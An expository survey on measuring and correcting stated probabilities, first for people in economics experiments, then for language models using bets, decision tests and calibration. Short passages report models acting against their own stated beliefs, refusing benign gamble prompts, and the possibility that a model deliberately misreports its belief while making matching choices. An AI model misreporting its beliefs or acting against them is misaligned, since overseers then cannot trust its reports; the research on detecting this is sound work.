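Inverting a curve requires different beliefs to lead to different reports, but different beliefs near 50% often lead to the same report. The dice statements had a true chance of 50% in 5% of cases, but participants reported 50% in 15.3% of cases.

Loss aversion can explain this, but smooth risk aversion can't, because under it any belief other than 50% moves the report at least a little, as in the table of square-root reports. A report of 50% pays 75 cents whatever happens, and a person may see that sum as already earned. Suppose each cent below it hurts twice as much as a cent above it pleases. Moving the report slightly above 50% raises one payment by as much as it lowers the other, so the move is worthwhile only if the event is more than twice as likely to happen as not. Anyone with a belief between one third and two thirds therefore stays at exactly 50%. Outside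 that range, the reported odds on the likelier outcome are half the believed odds, so a belief of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes a report of 67% (2 to 1).

This person's report of 67% can be corrected to a belief of 80%, but a report of 50% can't be corrected to a single belief because it falls on a flat stretch, where different beliefs produce the same report. Sonnemans and Offerman assigned the middle of the stretch to every such report, which gives a sensible average but can't restore the differences between the beliefs. Flat stretches can also occur at other values. The trained model in the earlier example has one at 90%, because it writes 90% for both its easy and its hard questions.

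With people, economists can remove the flat stretch by changing the payment. If they add a dollar whenever the event happens, a risk-neutral person still does best by reporting honestly, but no report between 0% and 100% guarantees the same sum either way, so the person has no safe choice to stay at. Economists can also shrink the losses. In the example, halving every shortfall below 75 cents cancels the doubled hurt, so the person reports honestly.

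An experiment with 183 students at the University of Amsterdam tested this second idea. Each student reported the known chance that a random number would fall in a given range, for 20 ranges, and was paid for one round chosen at random. One group was paid under the ordinary quadratic rule. In each of two other groups, the rule shrank every student's losses by the same factor. One of these groups had a moderate reduction, and the other had the reduction that earlier studies of loss aversion suggested for an average person. In the last group, each student first picked one of 12 coin-flip gambles, and the pick set that student's factor.

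| Payment rule | Average error (points) | Average pull toward 50% (points) | Share of reports at exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 12.0 | 39.8% |
| Losses shrunk moderately | 8.5 | 5.7 | 23.5% |
| Losses shrunk by the population average | 7.9 | −1.0 | 10.1% |
| Losses shrunk individually | 9.4 | 3.9 | 16.0% |

All three adjustments clearly beat the ordinary rule. The individual adjustment did a little worse than the average one, though the difference in error is well within chance. The benchmark for correcting each language model with its own profile is therefore a single correction for all models. But each student's factor was based on just one choice among 12 gambles, and a personal factor measured that noisily can easily do worse than a good average even when people really differ.

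### Belief and utility in the same choice

Better measurement doesn't answer a more basic objection to inferring beliefs from choices. Pennock and Wellman (2000), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, summarize a result from a 1988 paper by Kadane and Winkler: an observer who sees only what people choose can't separate what they believe from what they value. A choice depends on each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility, so doubling an outcome's probability relative to the others and halving its utility leaves every choice the same.

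Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates this with a woman whose paralyzed husband may recover within a year. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think the chance that he doesn't is 10%. But she might value money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together. If money is worth twice as much to her in that case, the same $10,000 limit implies that she thinks the chance he doesn't recover is about 18%. If it is worth three times as much, the implied chance is 25%.

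Measuring her curve with dice doesn't help, because the dice only show how she treats money when nothing else is at stake. The truth serum therefore has to assume that a dollar is worth the same to a participant whether or not the event happens, and its dice can't test this. The assumption seems harmless for the stock prices of an unnamed year, but it isn't for a participant's own health or the election of a favored candidate.

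Economists have found partial solutions. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, adds one choice after the report. Suppose a Democrat has reported a probability that the Democratic candidate will win, under a rule that gives more accurate reports a better chance of a prize. The researcher then offers a choice between two coin flips. The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The second gives either the prize or the donation, but not both. The donation makes a Democratic win slightly more likely, so someone who values the prize more after a win prefers the first flip. Valuing the prize more after a win also leads that person to report too high a probability of a win. The choice therefore shows whether the report was too high or too low, though not by how much.

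The 2023 paper goes further and recovers the belief itself, using a second event in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, with equal chances of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his health is settled, his wife doesn't care which he got, so her bets on that question are trustworthy. Say they imply a 60% chance that he had the drug if he recovers and 30% if he doesn't. These two numbers average to the known 50% only if her overall probability of recovery is two thirds. If he recovers, she sees a 40% chance that he had the placebo, so her probability of recovery without the drug is 40% of two thirds, divided by the 50% chance of a placebo, or about 53%. This method requires a new assumption, that she doesn't care about the treatment given the result, but it is easier to defend than the old one.

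### Betting on oneself

People sometimes care about a bet for reasons other than money. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, asked 610 students for the probability that they would score in the top half on a logic quiz. A computer then drew a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was no higher than the report, the student won a lottery ticket for scoring in the top half. Otherwise, the student won the ticket with a probability equal to that number. An honest report always gives the student the better of these two bets, whatever their attitude to risk.

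Students reported an average chance of 64.2% of being in the top half, when the true average is 50%. This excess may not all be overconfidence, because a high report also makes it more likely that the prize depends on the student's skill instead of luck, and people seem to enjoy that. For another group, the researchers replaced the lucky draw with a bet on the student's own results in a memory task, set to have the same odds. Every prize then depended on skill, and the average report fell to 54.5%. The researchers estimate that students deliberately exaggerated at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence and did not believe it.

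A curve based on bets on dice would have missed all of this, because dice involve no skill. The remedy was a comparison bet with the same attraction. Language models state higher probabilities for an answer when it appears in their own message than when it appears in the user's. Questions about urns won't reveal this gap, whatever its cause, so models may need a similar comparison.

### Payments that should be immune

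Economists can also try to design the reward so that risk attitude doesn't affect the report. The binarized scoring rule rewards a report with a chance of winning a fixed prize. A report of *r* earns a chance of 1−(1−*r*)² if the event happens and 1−*r*² if it doesn't. Because there is only one prize, people do best by maximizing their overall chance of winning it, whatever the shape of their utility function, and an honest report maximizes that chance.

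Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the method works. They told participants the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, for instance 8 in 10, and asked them to repeat that chance, with $8 as the prize. When the screen showed how each report would affect the chance of winning, 52.8% of the reports were wrong for chances other than 50%, and more of the wrong ones moved toward the center than toward the nearer extreme. When participants knew only that honesty would serve them best, 20.3% were wrong, and the wrong reports no longer tended toward the center. A third group started without the figures and learned them from feedback after each round. Across all chances, its share of wrong reports rose from about 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

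So people shade their reports toward the middle even under a rule that gives a risk-averse person no reason to. They seem to do this partly because they have trouble combining the two chances into one, since a calculator that did it for them reduced the false reports to 39.8%. The rest of the shading may occur because people like to get a decent result in either case, and shading lowers their expected payoff as little here as under the ordinary quadratic rule.

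This finding is a bigger problem for the theory than for the truth serum, because a curve measured on known chances captures the shading whatever its cause. A correction calculated from someone's choices between other gambles would capture only the part that risk attitude explains. Danz and colleagues measured risk attitudes separately, with lists of choices between sure sums and lotteries, and these didn't predict who misreported or who moved toward the center. That is weak evidence by itself, because the binarized rule is designed to stop risk attitude from mattering. The Amsterdam experiment is a fairer test because loss aversion should have mattered there, yet a gamble chosen by each student still added nothing to the population average.

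### What changes with a language model

Some of the economists' difficulties are smaller with a language model. Drawing a detailed curve for every person is slow and tiring, but a model can answer thousands of questions in fresh conversations.

The larger difference is that a model gains nothing from winning the dollars or points a prompt mentions. Economists can use a person's gambles to correct their reports because both are choices about the same money, so one utility function should govern both. How a model bets and how it states percentages both come from past training, perhaps from different examples and different rewards. Researchers have measured models' risk attitudes, but a model that bets cautiously may not hedge its reports.

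Assuming that it does could make things worse. If the model that states 90% and is right 75% of the time bets as cautiously as a person with square-root utility, the economists' formula would raise its 90% to 95%. Risk aversion explains why people report numbers too close to 50%, but models judging their own answers mostly report numbers too far from 50%. For a model, the measured curve is therefore the part of the method worth copying, and the utility formula behind it is at most a guess about the curve's shape.

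But a model asked for the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls in 100 can copy the 70% from the prompt. It will probably do so at every other percentage too, which would make the curve a straight line that corrects nothing. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, about four in five people who didn't see the payoffs also gave the number back. People who see the payoffs do shift their answers away from a number they have just read, which is why dice can reveal their distortion. A model's habit of writing 90% may appear only when it has to come up with a number itself.

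Researchers could use questions whose answers they know but leave out of the prompt, like the coin series of Sonnemans and Offerman or the life-expectancy questions on which models were overconfident. The model then has to form its own belief, which may be wrong, as it was for the people watching the coins. If the model writes 85% when the correct chance is 70%, researchers would also need its bets on the same question to tell a mistaken belief from a distorted report.

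## Checking that a model's reports and choices come from one belief

Suppose a model states a 90% probability for an event but will pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. The price can be used to correct the stated probability only if the same belief produces both. The price might instead come from a separate guess that the model makes whenever money comes up. Two studies from 2026 tested for a common belief, and both came close to finding one in the most capable models they tested. But neither method can show whether the stated probabilities are too extreme, which we need to know to correct them.

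### Information that the report leaves out

Yamin and colleagues used two tests to compare models' reports with their decisions in medical diagnosis. In the first, a model might state a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients and, in separate conversations, diagnose the disease in 40 of them. If the 30% reflects everything the model inferred from each patient's record, the disease should be as common among those 40 as among the other 60. If it is more common among the 40, the model's decisions draw on information that its stated probability leaves out.

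| | Diagnosed (40 patients) | Not diagnosed (60 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Report leaves nothing out | 12 sick (30%) | 18 sick (30%) |
| Report leaves something out | 24 sick (60%) | 6 sick (10%) |

In the bottom row, someone who predicts 30% for every patient has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who also looks at the model's decisions can predict 60% or 10% instead, which lowers the error by 29%, to 0.15. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of a failure this way.

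A model can pass this test even if its probabilities are inaccurate. If 20% of the patients were sick in both columns, the stated 30% would be wrong, but the model's choices would still add no information about who was sick. A model can pass whatever its attitude to risk, because caution changes how it acts on a belief without adding information about the patient. The test requires known outcomes, so researchers can't run it on questions that never resolve.

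### Choices that follow the report

A model that stated random probabilities and chose at random would pass the first test, because its choices would carry no information. The second test therefore checks whether a model's choices shift steadily as its stated probability rises. The next table shows the share of patients that two imaginary models diagnose at each stated probability.

| Stated probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Smallest step |
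|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 5% | 20% | 45% | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| Fails | 5% | 45% | 20% | 80% | 95% | −25 points |

The real experiment had a third action, deferring the diagnosis. Deferring may be common in the middle and rare at both ends, so its share needn't rise steadily. Yamin and colleagues therefore gave each action a weight from 0 to 1, representing how much better the action is when the patient is sick than when the patient is healthy, and had a computer search for weights that make the average rise at every step. The score is the smallest rise under the best weights. If it is negative, no weights make the average rise at every step.

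On the cases tested, a model that passes both tests behaves exactly like some agent that believes the stated probabilities and roughly maximizes expected utility. "Roughly" allows for random variation and for a pull toward default behavior, like the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four tasks with 200 cases each. Two tasks used real heart disease and diabetes records. The other two used simulated cases of children with fever or persistent crying, based on an expert's model of the possible causes. The table shows the percentage by which knowing a model's action improved predictions of the true condition, compared with using its stated probability alone.

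| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

A more sensitive statistical test found some leftover information in all 16 combinations. The researchers call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which is fair on average but not for the heart disease task. DeepSeek R1's actions improved predictions by 5% on average, but almost all of that came from heart disease, where the improvement was 22%.

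On the second test, choices clearly followed the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were compatible with choices that stayed flat over part of the range. Only Llama 4 Scout's choices on the fever cases moved in the wrong direction, by about one point at the worst step.

A model could fail the first test even if it reports its belief faithfully in every conversation, because it may reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. If the report follows one line of reasoning and the decision follows another, the decision adds a second opinion, which improves predictions. Comparing decisions with the average of many reports would show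 how much of the failure this explains.

Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the stated probabilities against the true outcomes. As expected, the leftover information remained, because relabeling every 30% as 20% doesn't change which patients are in the group or how the model treats them. A correction that keeps different numbers different and in the same order can't change whether the model passes the test.

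The tests therefore detect information lost between belief and report, which no correction can restore, but they miss consistent exaggeration that a correction could fix. For example, a model that writes 90% whenever it believes 75%, and 70% whenever it believes 60%, can pass both tests. A model that passes is still a good candidate for correction, because its stated numbers keep the information it acts on.

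### Sixteen answers and one hidden belief

Smolin and Wilder treated a model's belief as a hidden number and tried to predict all of the model's answers from it. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The questions were whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

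Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and one for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve described four decision problems in three ways each. For kidney disease, they went like this:

| Break-even probability | As a threshold | As a bet | As error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
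| 33.3% | Screen if the chance is at least 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 2 times a needless screening |
| 20% | Screen if the chance is at least 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 4 times a needless screening |
| 10% | Screen if the chance is at least 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 9 times a needless screening |
| 5% | Screen if the chance is at least 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 19 times a needless screening |

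A bet that wins *r* points with probability *p* and otherwise loses one point has an average gain of *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = 1/(*r* + 1). A model that maximizes its expected payoff should therefore give the same answer to all three versions in a row.

Write *z* for the hidden belief about a case. The chance that the model says yes to decision *j* is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} \;=\; \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

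so a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. The model says yes half the time when the log-odds of *z* equal −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*, and the corresponding probability is its fitted threshold for that decision. The stated probability *s* scatters around the belief according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1:

$$s \sim \text{Beta}\big(\varphi z,\; \varphi(1-z)\big), \qquad \text{average of } s = z$$

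A larger φ means less scatter. Smolin and Wilder fitted these quantities on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the probability reports and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

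The researchers also tried giving each case a second hidden number, which could affect the decisions but not the stated probability. If a model stated one belief and acted on another, the second number should have improved the predictions, but they hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence so far for the assumption behind a behavioral correction, that a model's reports and choices come from one belief.

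A correction also has to work on a single stated probability. For the best models, that one number recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers together provided. For example, if those other answers order 90% of pairs correctly and the single number orders 87% correctly, it recovers 37 of the 40 points above chance (50%), or about 93%.

To predict choices in new settings, Smolin and Wilder used one rule for every decision with a break-even probability τ*ⱼ*:

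$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} \;=\; \alpha + \beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right]$$

They fitted this rule on two domains and applied it to the third. In the hardest version of this test, they also left out one of the three wordings. For the most capable models, the rule still separated yes from no almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. The rule lost much more accuracy on less capable models.

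Those figures are for beliefs inferred from other decisions. When the researchers inferred beliefs from the reports instead, as a correction would have to, the results were similar, except that the explained variance fell for Werewolf. If the rule still ranked the cases well but got the levels wrong, stated numbers may relate to choices differently in Werewolf than in the other two domains. That difference could come from either the reporting function or the way the models choose.

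Weaker models also treated the three wordings differently. They often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold, so they would turn down some bets their own stated probabilities favored. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models, whose fitted thresholds were also closest to those in the instructions.

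### Why good predictions can't fix the scale

All these results depend on the assumption that reports of a hidden belief average out to the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder assumed this to give *z* a scale, and it can't be tested with their data.

Suppose a model's underlying belief is *b* and training has doubled the log-odds of its reports, so that it states 90% when it believes 75%. Its choices depend on α + β log(*b*/(1 − *b*)). The fitted *z* follows the reports, so its log-odds are twice those of *b*. The same choices therefore depend on α + (β/2) log(*z*/(1 − *z*)), which has the same form with a smaller slope. Every report and decision is predicted equally well whether the model believes 75% and exaggerates or believes 90% and responds less sharply to its belief.

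The fitted thresholds do contain a clue, because if the exaggerating model followed every instruction perfectly, they would be 20%, 5.9%, 1.2% and 0.3% instead of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. But a model that reports honestly and accepts bad bets would produce the same thresholds. The matched wordings help explain only the differences between them. If a model needs a belief of 35% to accept a bet and 20% to follow the equivalent threshold, the gap must come from how it treats bets, because the same report scale applies to both.

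The strongest models' thresholds matched the instructions fairly well, so their reports and choices are on roughly the same scale. Both may reflect the models' beliefs accurately, or both may contain the same distortion. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model told to screen at 10% may well write down an estimate of 15% and compare the two. Any exaggeration in the written number then affects the decision too, so the model's bets can't be used to correct it. Neither study included questions about the model's own answers, where overconfidence is the usual problem.

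In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the same assumption for the opposite purpose. They treated a model's stated probability as its belief so that they could infer from its diagnoses how it weighs different errors. A model that diagnoses a disease whenever it states at least 20% seems to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it states 20% when it believes 33.3%, it actually treats a missed case as only twice as bad. The researchers found similar results when they asked for the probability in other ways, which makes noise a less likely explanation but can't rule out a distortion common to all of them.

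People's choices are ambiguous in a similar way, as with the woman who insures against her husband's failure to recover. In the version of that example in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an observer who ignores how much more money is worth to her if he recovers would think her belief is 90% when it is 10%. Tsakas points out that this mistake is harmless if the observer only wants to predict her insurance purchases, but not if the observer wants to know what she believes. Zynda (2000) argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes expected utility theory.

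### An anchor outside the model's own numbers

To fix the scale, researchers would have to compare the model's belief with a chance they set themselves. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt in which a model chooses between a *p*% chance of $100 and a chance of $100 described in words. Researchers could replace the words with an event, such as $100 if this patient has kidney disease, and vary *p* until the model switches its choice.

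Both options offer the same prize, so its value doesn't affect the choice. A model that wants the prize should bet on the event whenever it believes the event is more likely than *p*, whatever its attitude to risk. If the model that states 90% switches at 75%, its belief, measured against known chances, is 75%. The original prompt also told the model to answer without reasoning, which makes it less likely to write down an estimate and compare it with *p*.

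This anchor assumes that the model has no other reason to care about the event and that it treats known and unknown odds alike. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites evidence that language models, like many people, prefer known odds. Researchers could check for this preference by also offering the opposite bet. If a model switches at 60% when it bets that the patient is sick and at 30% when it bets that the patient is healthy, the two numbers add up to 10 points less than 100%. Splitting the shortfall evenly puts the model's belief that the patient is sick at 65%.

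Andrews describes another approach, which uses no stated probabilities at all. A model gets a budget to divide between tickets that pay if the patient is sick and tickets that pay if the patient is healthy, at a series of different prices. Suppose it buys equal numbers when the prices are 75 cents and 25 cents. It will then have the same amount of money in either case, so an extra dollar is worth the same in both, and only a belief of 75% explains the purchase. (This again assumes that the model has no other stake in the patient's health.)

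The purchases can also contradict each other. If the model buys more of the "sick" tickets when both kinds cost the same, it must assign sickness the higher probability. If the "sick" tickets then become the cheaper kind, it shouldn't buy fewer of them than of the others. Andrews gives an exact test for whether a whole set of purchases can be explained by one belief and one utility function in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. Nobody seems to have run this test on a language model. Passing it would show only that the purchases are consistent, since the belief behind them could still be badly wrong.

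### Training models to act on their stated probabilities

If a model's choices don't follow its reports, developers can train the model so that they do. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they added the penalty for each of the two possible errors and asked for a probability and a decision together.

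Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Merely mentioning the costs also moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond sampling noise, although the evidence about the student hadn't changed. For small models like these, a bet and a report from separate conversations may not come from one belief.

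The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own average probability, paired with the decision that follows from it. Contradictions fell for every model and stayed almost as low in new domains. But when training left out a whole class of payoffs, such as bets and trades, the models still got 16% to 43% of those decisions wrong. Training on written calculations worked better, and three of the larger models then got fewer than 2% of their decisions wrong on familiar wordings.

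*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that gather evidence step by step. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object and writes before each move which cups could still hide it. Before training, the agents often listed several possible answers and then guessed anyway. Across three models and three sets of tasks, they did this on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still had more than one answer. The researchers then rewarded moves that the evidence justified, without scoring the written lists, and the rate fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The lists did not become consistently more accurate.

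So training can make choices and stated beliefs agree, but it can also remove the evidence needed to correct the stated probabilities. The model in our example states 90% but pays only up to 75 cents. If developers trained it with Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues' method, it would learn to pay up to 90 cents. Its reports would be as overconfident as before, but its bets would no longer reveal the overconfidence. Researchers would have to measure the bets before this training, or train the reports to match the bets instead.

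### Whether outputs can settle what a model believes

Some researchers doubt that any test of outputs can establish what a model believes. Yamin and colleagues describe passing their tests as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it. A sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its belief and make choices that fit the false report.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts, and every verdict in the training data is right. A model that says what it believes and a model that predicts what the engineer would say then earn the same rewards. They differ only on code whose bugs the engineer can't spot. If training depends only on behavior and nothing else favors one of these models, it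 can't guarantee the honest one. This suggests that bets won't expose the difference if the engineer also decides who wins them. The theorem doesn't show that the dishonest model is likely, and real training may well favor one over the other.

Examining a model's internal activations doesn't yet solve the problem. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small maze. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activations and its values from its moves. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it.

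By this measure, the average gap between belief and action shrank from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving. But the measure relies on estimated values that predicted new moves poorly. They predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. Changing the activations also had little effect on the model's moves, so the information researchers can read from a model's activations may not be the information it acts on.

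Correcting a model's stated probabilities doesn't require settling this question. The known chances at which the model switches its bets are useful if they are closer to the real frequencies than the probabilities it states, whether or not they reflect what the model believes.

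## Measuring the profile from bets

Researchers can estimate the probability a model assigns to a claim by offering it the same bet at many prices and finding the price at which it accepts half the time. They then adjust for how cautious the model is on bets where the chance of winning is given. Researchers have tried each step, but nobody seems to have run the whole procedure to correct stated probabilities.

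### Designing the bets

To design a bet, the researcher first chooses the break-even probability to test. When Yamin and colleagues trained models to act on their stated probabilities, they fixed the stake at 100 and set the payout to 100 divided by the break-even probability. For a break-even probability of 80%, the model risks 100 to receive 125 if the event happens. The same numbers can describe an insurance premium and its payout, or the price of a contract and what it pays. Rounding the payout shifts the break-even probability a little, so Yamin and colleagues recalculated it from the numbers in the prompt.

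| Intended break-even probability | Stake | Rounded payout | Gain if it happens | Actual break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50.0% |
| 75% | 100 | 133 | 33 | 75.2% |
| 90% | 100 | 111 | 11 | 90.1% |
| 95% | 100 | 105 | 5 | 95.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 101 | 1 | 99.0% |

Whole-number payouts are too coarse near certainty, because none has a break-even probability between 98% and 99%. Raising the stake to 10,000 allows finer steps, but larger stakes also make some models more cautious.

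The researcher can show all the prices in one list or offer each in its own conversation. A list takes fewer conversations, but its range may suggest an answer, such as a price near the middle. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) therefore presented each choice separately, without hinting that there were others, and put each option first half the time. The stated probability also needs its own conversation, with no mention of payoffs.

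Using several wordings is better than using one, because Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often need a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. Researchers also have to distinguish declining a bet from declining to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer every time Mikaelson and colleagues offered it gambles over its own tokens. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Counting such refusals as rejected bets would make the model look extremely cautious.

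### Finding the switch point

Write τ for the break-even probability of a bet. A simple curve for the model's choices is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{accept})}{\Pr(\text{decline})} \;=\; a - b\,\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}, \qquad b > 0$$

The model accepts half the time when the log-odds of τ equal *a*/*b*. Suppose it accepts 18 of 20 bets at a break-even probability of 60%, 10 of 20 at 67% and 2 of 20 at 75%. The fitted curve then crosses one half at about 67%.

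Many recent models instead switch abruptly, taking every bet up to some price and none above it. Repeating the same offers then adds little information, and precision depends on how closely the prices are spaced. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol chose between a gamble worth 10 tokens on average and a sure amount in whole tokens. Its estimated switch point was 9.5 tokens, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, as one would expect if it gambled when offered 9 tokens and took the sure amount when offered 10. Starting with widely spaced prices and then adding finer ones around the switch locates it more precisely with few extra offers.

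*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for decisions at nine thresholds and inferred a belief only when the decisions switched once. The decisions of strong reasoning models almost always switched once. If a model switches back and forth, the fitted curve still gives a number, but that number may mean very little.

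### Subtracting the margin

A cautious model accepts a bet only if the odds are better than break-even. The margin is how much better they have to be, and researchers can measure it on lotteries with known odds.

Suppose the model that states 90% for its answer accepts bets on it up to a break-even probability of 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Researchers then offer it bets on drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls in 100. The odds of red are 1.5 to 1, but the model accepts only up to a break-even probability of 50%, or 1 to 1. It therefore wants odds 1.5 times as good as break-even. If it is equally cautious about its answer, its belief has odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%. On the log-odds scale, the margin is a number to add:

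belief = switch point on the answer + (known chance − switch point on the urn)

Without this adjustment, the researcher would infer a belief of 67% and lower the stated 90% too much. The adjustment assumes that the model bets on its own answers the same way it bets on an urn, and that a margin measured at 60% also holds at 75%.

### Using the size of a bet

Accepting or declining a bet shows only whether a model's belief is above or below one price, but a model that chooses its own stake can reveal more in a single answer. The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, where a win pays as much as a loss costs, that stake is a share *f* = 2*p* − 1 of the bankroll, where *p* is the probability of winning. So a model that follows the rule and stakes 40% of its bankroll believes it has a 70% chance of winning.

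Many bettors stake less to avoid large swings. If a model stakes a fixed fraction *k* of the Kelly amount, then

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{f}{k}\right)$$

and for *k* = ½ the same 40% stake implies a belief of 90%. Researchers can estimate *k* from known odds. A model that stakes 20% on an urn with 70 red balls in 100 is betting half the Kelly amount. But if the prompt tells the model to maximize its average winnings, it should stake everything on any favorable bet, so the size of the stake says nothing more about its belief.

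*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a preregistered pilot, tested whether stakes indicate accuracy. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether each answer would be right and bet on their predictions at even odds. They started with 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency and could stake from 1 to 100,000 on each prediction. The table shows all 5,400 bets.

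| Stake | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger stakes went with more accurate predictions, but the amounts can't be read as Kelly bets. At even odds, a Kelly bettor who staked 40,000 of 1,000,000 would believe it had only a 52% chance of winning, and these predictions were almost always right. The models had to spread their money over 150 bets in each round, so they couldn't have staked close to the Kelly amount on each.

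The table may also overstate how well stakes track confidence within a round. The models learned the results after each round, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth. Their bankrolls also grew, which raised the limit on the average stake from about 6,700 in the first round to about 29,000 in the last. Large stakes and accurate predictions would therefore both be more common in later rounds even if stakes within each round were random. In one run, Qwen also staked the minimum on everything in the first round, which accounts for 150 of the 871 smallest bets. Expressing each stake as a share of the current bankroll and comparing bets within rounds would show how much of the pattern remains.

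The preregistered hypotheses were about accuracy and learning, not stakes. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The questions were also about other models' answers, so we don't yet know whether stakes work as well on a model's own answers, where overconfidence is the main problem.

### Models that bet against their stated beliefs

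Another experiment was less encouraging. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The researchers first measured each model's belief, both from the probability it stated and from the probabilities it assigned to the answers "true" and "false". They then showed the model a market price and asked it to bet up to $100, aiming to maximize either its average winnings or their long-run growth.

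A model that believes Yes is 60% likely should bet on Yes when the market probability is 45%. Under either goal and either measure of belief, each model chose the side its measured belief favored at most 79% of the time. In many of these comparisons, the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. With the growth goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet for their measured beliefs than a bet of zero would have been.

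Most of the models understood the task. In a warm-up with a fair coin and a market price of 25% or 75%, six of the seven always bet on the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got the amounts exactly right. Random variation doesn't explain the mismatch between bets and stated beliefs well either, because each model's choices of side were consistent across the two goals, with a correlation of about 0.9.

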